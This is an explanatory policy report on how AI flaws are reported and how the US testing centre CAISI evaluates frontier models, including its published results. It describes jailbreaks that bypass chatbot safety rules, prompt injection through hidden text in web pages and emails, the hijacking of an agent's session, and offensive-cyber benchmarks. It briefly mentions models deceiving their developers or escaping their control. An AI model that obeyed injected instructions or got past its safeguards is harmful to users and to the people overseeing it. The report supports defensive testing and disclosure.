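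The White House's June 2025 order, *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, gave the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to bring "AI software vulnerabilities" into their existing processes for managing flaws. It also directed them to share signs that someone had broken into an AI system. The wording plainly covers the Langflow error. Whether it covers a model that follows instructions in hidden text is less clear, because that weakness is in what the model learned.

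A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Existing centres, such as WaterISAC, each serve one industry. The AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, because banks, hospitals and power companies all use AI. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director would create it. Members would probably share warnings about both AI-assisted attacks and vulnerabilities in models, so the centre would cover both meanings of "AI vulnerability".

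The centre does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. In February, CISA's Nick Andersen called the plan "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were still discussing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and did not want to duplicate the work of private groups.

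IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, had already objected on similar grounds. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using existing centres. IT-ISAC has an interest in that proposal because it is one of those centres, but the proposal is reasonable for threats to banks or hospitals, which already have their own. It works less well for flaws that several models share, because the models' developers are the people who most need to share information with each other.

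In October 2025 an organisation that appears to be private announced the launch of its own "AI-ISAC" in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). It is separate from the federal project of the same name, though the two could easily be confused.

Some members of Congress want a more formal system. A version of H.R. 9333 dated 20 June (House Science Committee, 2026) provides for guidelines on reporting and tracking AI flaws and a national database of them. It also supports automated reporting, which would help researchers who now have to copy the same details into a dozen forms.

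### CERT/CC's cases on chatbot safeguards

CERT/CC, sponsored by Homeland Security and CISA, already takes AI cases. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a note about a jailbreak of one OpenAI model. Three months later it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which covers several developers.

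The second note describes two ways of framing a conversation to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. Both worked on several AI services and could lead a model to produce illicit or dangerous content. CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025 and revised it four days later. Its identifier, VU#667211, comes from CERT/CC's own series and let people refer to the problem by one name across different companies' chatbots.

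Developers could also reply in the note. The Chinese company DeepSeek promised in its statement, which CERT/CC recorded, to keep improving its model's protections. This promise is much vaguer than a patch, since customers have nothing to install and can't compare version numbers to find out whether the chatbot is now safe.

Both notes concern dangerous content rather than computer break-ins. CERT/CC could have excluded them under a strict definition of "security", and some companies' security programmes send content problems elsewhere. Because CERT/CC is willing to publish such notes, it is the most useful federally funded contact for a researcher who finds a flaw affecting several developers.

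### FLARE-AI's form and routing

Many AI researchers have never heard of CERT/CC or of the developers' own reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues found this problem, among others, when they compared twelve reporting systems. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source website that turns one set of answers into a flaw report for many recipients. University researchers led the project with a colleague from the AI company Hugging Face. They consulted 49 people, including staff of CISA, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and released the site on 1 July 2026. Two members of CERT/CC's parent institute advised the project and helped connect it to VINCE, but FLARE-AI is not a government service.

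The form starts with three yes-or-no questions. The first two ask whether the flaw has already harmed anyone and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers determine which questions come next. A third asks about child sexual abuse material, which the site does not accept. Researchers wanted a short form and the companies that receive reports wanted detail, so only six fields are compulsory. A report on the email assistant might fill them like this:

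| Required field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | An identifier (contact details are optional) |
| System | The assistant, its version and the model it uses |
| Classification | No known harm so far, but an attacker could use it |
| Description | The assistant follows instructions in web pages it reads |
| Impact | Loss of private files |
| Time | Date and time of the test |

The full form has up to 30 fields. The optional ones include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how reliably it occurs, and a session identifier that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. Reporters can also state whether they have published the flaw or plan to. Recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first, but among the existing forms only CERT/CC's and Google's include a field for it.

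FLARE-AI then suggests recipients. For the email assistant, it should suggest the developer and, because this is a security flaw, CERT/CC. If the assistant had already leaked someone's files, it should add public databases of AI incidents. Reporters make the final choice and can download the report to send themselves. At launch, however, Zhu and colleagues described the site as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For most recipients, it produced a file and a list of addresses.

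When a report arrives in VINCE, CERT/CC staff and the institute's AI security team review it and can arrange disclosure with every affected developer, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a CVE number if appropriate.

CISA's change of platforms complicates this route. A FLARE-AI report sent to the older VINCE reaches CERT/CC, but the reporter may need to file it again through VINCE-NT to involve CISA.

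FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, which avoids the collection of unfixed flaws that worries critics of Gold Eagle. But without a store to check against, it probably can't detect duplicates. Security researchers warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system. Each recipient would then have to sort them out. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

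### Whether Gold Eagle accepts AI-system flaws

No public document states that Gold Eagle accepts reports of flaws in AI models. The order in the Federal Register limits the clearinghouse's task to "software vulnerabilities", and the White House announcement refers to "cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Neither document excludes AI products. The Langflow error would qualify as a software vulnerability, and the Claude Code flaw very likely would too, since it has a CVE number and a patch.

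The email assistant is a harder case. Its maker could report the missing approval step as a software flaw, but the model's tendency to obey hidden text has no obvious place in a system built to match, rank and patch faulty code. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice almost certainly falls outside Gold Eagle's scope.

An independent researcher probably couldn't submit any of these to Gold Eagle anyway. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a summary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins from the launch period, noted that the clearinghouse was not available for public use. Carnegie Mellon University described FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as "positioned to be links" in the reporting chain that includes the clearinghouse, which sounds more like a hope than an existing arrangement. Both Gold Eagle and FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, but there is no public sign that either sends them to the other.

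The same uncertainty affects companies' legal protection. The 2015 information-sharing law defines a vulnerability broadly enough that a bank could probably share the email assistant's flaw under it, because the flaw helps a stranger get past a security control. A report that a chatbot flatters its users would be much harder to fit within that definition.

### Safe harbour for AI researchers

Researchers who test models have no general safe harbour from lawsuits, so their protection depends on each developer's policy. The promise not to sue that CISA and NSA recommended in their July guide is optional, and it covers only research that follows the company's policy. If that policy excludes jailbreaks, a researcher who tests for them may have no protection. The 36% of AI vendors without a reporting channel are unlikely to have made such a promise.

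Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) introduced a paper by 34 experts in computing, law and other fields, who drafted legal language that developers could adopt to protect good-faith research. They also proposed rewards for people who report AI flaws. Some companies already offer rewards, but Anthropic's programme for model safety was open only to invited researchers when it began in 2024.

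A developer that promised not to sue researchers could still close their accounts. Testing a hosted chatbot requires an account, and the tests may break the terms of use. Software researchers face this problem less often, since someone studying a free image library, for example, can download a copy and test it at home. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on generative AI, finding that the obstacles came mostly from companies' control over their platforms rather than from the law it was reviewing.

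The Justice Department tells federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main computer-crime law when the evidence shows good-faith security research. But as TechInformed points out, this is internal guidance that gives researchers no enforceable right. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors or prevent companies from suing. It would be a poor fit for research into whether a chatbot gives harmful advice, which may not count as security research.

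Flaws involving child sexual abuse material pose a separate danger, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. A developer's promise can't change that, so FLARE-AI directs people who find these flaws to the appropriate authorities.

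## The testing agreements between CAISI and five AI developers

Five American developers have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing office within NIST, examine their models before public release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They often give CAISI versions with the safety measures weakened or removed. Other outside testers usually have to wait for a model's release and then use an account that the developer can close. No law requires the developers to give CAISI this access, and most of the terms they agreed with the government are unpublished.

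### The first two agreements

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, after President Biden's 2023 order on AI. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the company would also research together how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks.

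Trump revoked Biden's order five months later, but the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived. This is an argument for making such agreements voluntary, because a new president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day but has less reason to cancel an arrangement the companies are content to keep.

### The new name and mandate of 2025

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety". The new center was to be the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. According to SSTI, an organisation that follows science and innovation policy, the center's tasks included voluntary agreements with developers and guidelines on the security of AI systems. In an advocacy group's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core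 mission under a new name".

That was a fair description of the testing, but Lutnick also gave CAISI work that the old institute had not had. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists two such tasks: guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. These tasks could conflict with testing. If CAISI published a finding that an American model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could cite it to justify restricting that model, and CAISI would then have to argue against a restriction based on its own work.

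A week before the office was renamed, Lutnick said at an awards ceremony that companies want a place to have a model checked, and added, "we're not going to regulate it".

### The agreements of May 2026

CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), reports had come out a day earlier that the administration was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and government clearance of new models. Companies that feared compulsory clearance had a reason to show that a voluntary arrangement could work. But the negotiations had probably begun well before that week, so fear of clearance can't be the whole explanation.

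The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. These were almost certainly the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, since a spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) instead described a renegotiated deal with the three new companies.

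Meta was not among the five developers. In June the administration was pressing it to join, and *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer still holding out. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on the same effort, as its title suggests. No agreement between Meta and CAISI appears to have been announced by early December.

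Meta's absence matters partly because the company has previously let anyone download its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. A developer cannot take a model back once its weights are public, but if a test finds a problem before release, the developer can still fix it or keep the weights private.

Meta did sign a different document, the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Its voluntary steps include internal controls, an outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names six signatories, and the list does not match CAISI's partners.

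| Company | Agreement with CAISI | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, later updated | Yes |
| OpenAI | August 2024, later updated | Yes |
| Google (DeepMind) | May 2026 | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | No |
| xAI | May 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | None announced | Yes |
| Nvidia | None announced | Yes |

The accord is a poor substitute for a CAISI agreement. An audit of a company's controls can show whether staff follow the company's own rules, but finding out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent requires testing the model.

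### Legal form and public terms

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. It usually creates no legally enforceable duties, but this depends on the wording, and individual clauses, such as one on confidentiality, can be binding. Officials have called the Anthropic and OpenAI documents memoranda of understanding. NIST calls the three newer ones simply "agreements", so their legal form is uncertain.

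One possibility is a cooperative research and development agreement, which federal laboratories often sign with companies. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay the company, and it can withhold the results of the joint work from public-records requests for up to five years. A developer would probably like that protection, but nothing public indicates that Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI received it.

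None of the five agreements appears to be public in full. Outsiders know about them from the two announcements, which total about two pages. According to these, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, the parties do research together, and the government gives feedback. The 2026 announcement adds that the agreements support testing in classified settings and that the drafters left them flexible enough to accommodate rapid changes in AI.

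Important legal terms of the agreements are unpublished, including how much notice a developer must give, how long CAISI may keep a model, how either side can end the arrangement, and whether CAISI needs the developer's consent to publish what it finds. A right to veto publication would make the tests much less useful to everyone except the developer and the government.

Federal law gives developers some protection whatever the agreements contain. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and agencies can withhold confidential business information from public-records requesters. These rules deter careless or dishonest officials but would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a government laboratory and copying a model.

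### How a test proceeds

Nobody has published a full test protocol, but the announcements and accounts of earlier tests show the main steps. Suppose a developer wants to release a new model on 1 September.

The developer first has to tell CAISI that the model is coming. The later steps depend on this notice because CAISI has no independent way to find out what a company is training. The 2024 announcement covers "major new models" but doesn't define the term. An update that a company regards as minor could still be much better at finding software flaws, and the company would have to decide whether to tell CAISI about it. In this example, the developer gives notice in late July.

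The two sides then agree on how the testers will access the model. The simplest way is to open a private connection to the developer's servers, through which CAISI sends questions and receives answers. The developer keeps the weights, with little risk of theft, but may be able to see the government's questions. Alternatively, a copy of the model can run on computers that the government controls, which protects the questions but exposes the weights to more people and machines. The announcements do not specify which method CAISI uses, and it may well differ between tests.

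In early August CAISI receives a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which developers provide "frequently", according to NIST. This version lets testers measure what the model can do. An ordinary chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but the refusal doesn't show whether the model could do so. If it could, only the safeguards protect the public, and someone may later get around them with a jailbreak.

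They also need a version with the safeguards in place, to test how hard the safeguards are to break. In 2025 Anthropic gave American and British government testers a range of configurations, from unprotected models to fully protected ones, and let them see how its filters scored requests. Testers who see those scores can tell whether an attack nearly worked and improve it much faster than outsiders who see only a refusal.

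The testing combines several methods. When the American and British institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they used questions, tasks that the model had to carry out as an agent, and open-ended probing by experts. Questions are quick to mark but reveal little about whether a model can complete a long attack. Agent tasks test this better but take more time and computing power.

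Some of the tests need a classified environment. An expert who writes a test about nuclear or biological weapons may have to draw on secret information, and the right answers may also be secret. The model then has to run on systems approved for such material. A test of whether a model can break into an ordinary web server would not benefit from secrecy. Commerce's 2025 announcement had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations, so the 2026 agreements extended its work considerably. Nextgov reported that the three new companies' models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST's wording allows for such testing without committing to it.

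Evaluators from other agencies can join in through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. The institute formed it in November 2024 because no single agency had all the necessary experts. For example, a chemist from a national laboratory can judge whether a model's instructions for a synthesis would work, which a computer scientist at NIST probably couldn't. The founding members included the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. NSA and CISA took part through their parent departments, as did ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. Members regularly give feedback on evaluations.

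In the third week of August the testers report a new jailbreak to the developer. Under the 2024 agreements the American institute planned to give such feedback together with its British counterpart. The 2026 announcement doesn't mention Britain. It refers to "driving voluntary product improvements". The developer can strengthen a filter, retrain the model, remove a feature or postpone the release. It can also accept the risk and release the model on 1 September as planned.

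Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the version CAISI tested in early August may differ from the one the public gets. A change made to improve the model's coding could also make it better at writing exploits. If CAISI waits for the final version, it has only days to test it, and the developer has almost no time to fix anything. No agreement can fully solve this problem, but tests after release help because they apply to the model people are using.

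### What the tests cover

CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm DWT. The table shows the wider coverage, as far as it is known from public documents.

| Subject | In the agreements? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Yes | The June order calls for a separate, classified test |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Some tests need classified facilities |
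| Help with chemical weapons | Yes | Some tests need classified facilities |
| Security of the AI system | Yes, as a research aim | No published list of the attacks that testers must try |
| Models after release | Yes | No published schedule |
| Foreign models | No, CAISI tests them separately | CAISI has no agreement with their developers |
| Models that only a developer's staff use | Unclear | The announcements focus on public releases |
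| Models that act against their developer's wishes | Unclear | The 2026 announcement doesn't mention them |
| Bias, privacy, harm to children | Apparently not | Outside the national-security focus |

The system's security is its resistance to attacks such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. A model can be vulnerable to these attacks even if it contains no information about viruses or nerve agents.

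NIST describes CAISI as leading evaluations of both "U.S. and adversary systems". CAISI doesn't need permission to evaluate a foreign model when the developer has published the weights, as leading Chinese companies often do, because the government can download the model and run it. CAISI can also publish whatever it likes about a Chinese model, but it needs the voluntary cooperation of American companies to test their models early.

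The most serious gap in the agreements may be models used only inside a company. A developer can use its strongest model for months on its own research before anyone outside hears of it, and the model could leak or be stolen during that time. CAISI has tested some models that remained unreleased, but the developers chose which ones to show it, and there may be others.

It is also unclear how much CAISI looks for models that deceive their developers or escape their control. The research promised in the 2024 announcement was to be "across a range of risk areas", which could include this. The newer announcement refers to national-security capabilities and risks, which could also include it on a generous reading. CAISI has since published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, so its staff are at least working on the subject.

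Ordinary consumer harms seem to fall outside the agreements. A chatbot that gives teenagers bad medical advice may do more damage this year than one that can answer some chemistry questions, but CAISI's mandate gives it little reason to test for this. Courts and consumer regulators deal with such harms, mostly after they have happened.

### What CAISI cannot require

No public document gives CAISI the power to delay a release, and it does not issue licences. It can't order a developer to fix a flaw or fine a developer for ignoring its advice. A developer can refuse a request for more access unless an unpublished term of its agreement requires it to provide that access.

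In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Burke compares CAISI's testing with car safety testing. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set national standards. CAISI does the equivalent of the crash tests, but it cannot set binding standards and has stopped publishing its results.

The American government doesn't approve each new car before it goes on sale. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the government can order a recall if they don't. A compulsory system for AI could similarly require developers to meet a standard and let the government act when a product fails. It would not have to involve a licence for every model, which the June order took care to rule out.

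Other parts of the government have stronger powers than CAISI. They can refuse to buy a company's products, and the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that they can sometimes do much more. Officials from several of these agencies may have seen CAISI's test results, so a developer may take a worrying result more seriously than CAISI's own powers would justify.

DWT's lawyers raise this concern from the companies' side, asking whether the government could use early access under the June order to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. They are mainly concerned with the review that the order told the Treasury, NSA and CISA to design around a secret threshold. The White House completed the framework for that review in August but had not published it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The same concern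 applies to CAISI's testing if it shares results with that review. DWT expects CAISI to play a meaningful part in the newer reviews because so much of the government's expertise is there.

### Money, staff and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. The British body therefore receives around $80 million, though Britain has far fewer leading AI companies. Anthropic promised participants in Project Glasswing free computing worth ten times CAISI's annual budget.

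The government does not appear to publish a current headcount for CAISI. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is a guess, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's capacity may be larger, because staff from other agencies help through the TRAINS Taskforce and developers may pay for the computing used in tests. But a small team that has to test several companies' models within weeks of each other cannot test everything.

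CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026, a new director lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements but resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of CAISI (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

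By October, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the new name doesn't mean that the office now studies only AI that is more intelligent than people. NIST uses the new name in official documents, but most records of the agreements are under the older one.

Control is also moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. Cairncross left in November, so his former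 office, like CAISI, has an acting head.

A White House official justified the move by pointing to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters also think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hopes that nonpartisan experts can make such decisions, according to ABC News.

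CAISI, with $10 million and a part-time director, could benefit from the White House's backing. But the White House is also promoting American AI companies abroad and has asked them to police themselves, so it has more reasons than NIST does to prefer favorable results. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on particular AI systems. The office has continued to publish guidance, including a draft on measuring how much a model helps someone do harm. NIST says the draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Guidance on running tests is useful to other testers, but it doesn't show how a particular company's model performed.

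### Whether a voluntary tester can be independent

CAISI depends on the companies it tests for access to their models. A developer can hand over a model late, withhold one, or stop cooperating. Even if it never does, CAISI staff may write gentler reports without being asked, because they know a harsh one could lose them access to the next model. The companies most worth testing may also be the least willing to take part. Meta stayed out of the agreements for months while the White House publicly pressed it to join, and a smaller company would face less pressure.

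The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". CAISI's tests produce evidence, but people outside the government can't verify it while the reports stay private. They have to trust that CAISI tested the right things and that the developer acted on the results.

The best reply is that companies share more with testers when sharing is voluntary. Developers have shown CAISI unreleased models and removed the safeguards for its testers. A law written in 2024 would probably have required much less, because its drafters could not have known what testers would want two years later. It would also have given companies' lawyers a reason to supply only what it required and dispute the rest. Lawmakers can take years to update a statute, while CAISI renegotiated its agreements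 with two companies and added classified testing for three others.

The agreements are voluntary, but they are more stable than that suggests because developers also benefit from them. Developers learn about flaws from people with secret knowledge that the companies cannot hire or buy. They can also tell customers and politicians that the government has looked at their models. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it does not see the tests as a nuisance. A cynic could argue that companies also cooperate with CAISI because doing so is their best protection against a hostile regulator.

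The argument about depth is persuasive when CAISI and the developer want the same thing from a test. A developer doesn't want its model to help terrorists, and will usually be glad to hear about a jailbreak it can fix in a week. The argument is much weaker when acting on a finding would be expensive, for example if CAISI concluded that a company should hold back its main product for three months while a competitor released one. The company would have a strong incentive to dispute the result, and CAISI could only try to persuade it.

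A law could keep most of the benefits of voluntary access. Congress could require developers to notify CAISI of any model above a certain level of ability and to allow a basic test, and leave deeper access to agreements like the present ones. One drawback is that companies might become more guarded if a regulator enforced the testing. But CAISI would no longer depend on developers' voluntary cooperation to learn that these models existed.

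## What the government's tests have found

NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by 5 May 2026. CAISI has published reports on only a handful, mostly about Chinese models. The public knows about its tests of American models mainly from two joint reports from 2024, a few accounts by developers, and the comparison scores in the reports on Chinese models.

### The joint tests of 2024

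The first results came from tests that the American institute ran with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In November 2024 the two bodies reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December on OpenAI's o1. They tested both models before release and published the reports shortly after it.

The American testers found that Claude solved 32.5% of the 40 public hacking puzzles in Cybench and o1 solved 45%. The best comparison model solved 35%. These scores are mainly of historical interest, since CAISI now lists Cybench among its historical benchmarks and uses harder ones. The testers also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that anyone could find online.

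### ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's safeguards

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found in their systems. OpenAI wrote about ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The full attack combined ordinary software weaknesses with hijacking the model itself and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

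Anthropic asked American and British testers to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. The testers found several jailbreaks and a weakness to hidden instructions. Anthropic patched most of these individually, but one jailbreak worked on such a wide range of requests that the company redesigned part of the safeguard system.

These are the best public examples of the testing agreements working as their supporters promise. But the companies wrote the accounts themselves after making the repairs, and they had little reason to describe findings they had disputed or left unfixed.

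### DeepSeek and the eight-month gap

CAISI published its first large evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models were behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models. In November CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also scored how closely the model's answers matched the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, according to NIST's page on the evaluation.

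The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) published on 1 May, explains its method in more detail. CAISI gave the model nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five subjects: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then combined the results with a technique that schools use to compare students who have sat different exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

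1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI's software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once, giving each of the five subjects equal weight. The results are reported on a scale where a 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its model matched American models that were only about two months old.

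Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97%, so close to the top that they barely separate it from GPT-5.5. The large gaps are on three others:

- hacking puzzles, 32% against 71%;
- PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, 44% against 78%;
- ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, 46% against 79%.

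CAISI keeps PortBench private, and its version of ARC-AGI-2 is not public either, so outsiders cannot repeat two of the three tests that matter most to the result. Keeping the questions private makes sense because public ones can end up in a model's training data, and a model that has seen the answers looks more capable than it is. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it harder to argue that it picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly. The hacking score is less reliable because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the puzzles.

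In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were worse value than American ones. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it judged comparable in ability and price. The results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures count against any suspicion that CAISI, a government office that promotes American AI, grades Chinese models harshly.

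### GLM-5.2, and scores for American models

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it was about as capable as an American model from December 2025. In cybersecurity it was only about four months behind, matching Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

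The assessment's appendix is also the most detailed public record of how CAISI rates American models. The table shows percentage scores on the tests where the models differ most, plus one mathematics test for comparison.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
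| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is the most relevant of these to software flaws. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can, as attackers do after a software update. Its score depends on how far it gets, from crashing V8 to running arbitrary commands.

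Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing, led clearly on this test. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of 285 hacking puzzles, but the difference is within the margin of error. These results fit Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in exploiting known flaws.

CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters for these capability tests, although the public versions have them on. The models kept any tendency to refuse that their developers had trained into them, so these scores may still understate the models' ability.

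CAISI's results on GLM-5.2's own safeguards were mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where the instructions had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models. For that test, CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a high score could mean that a model gives dangerous help or that it confidently gives false answers.

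Testers also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI then used a program that keeps generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones. Testing only the known attacks would have made the model seem much safer.

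### Kimi K3

On 23 July, a week after NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American and British bodies published a joint test of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Unusually, the report came out after Moonshot had launched the model, on 16 July, but before it released the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. This gave network defenders a few days' notice of what attackers would soon be able to download.

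*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own assessment had put GLM-5.2's score at 21.4%, and neither publication explains the difference. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 against "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

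| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the single complete attack that Kimi K3 could break into small, weakly defended business networks by itself, if someone directed it and gave it initial access. That seems fair, but with one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker.

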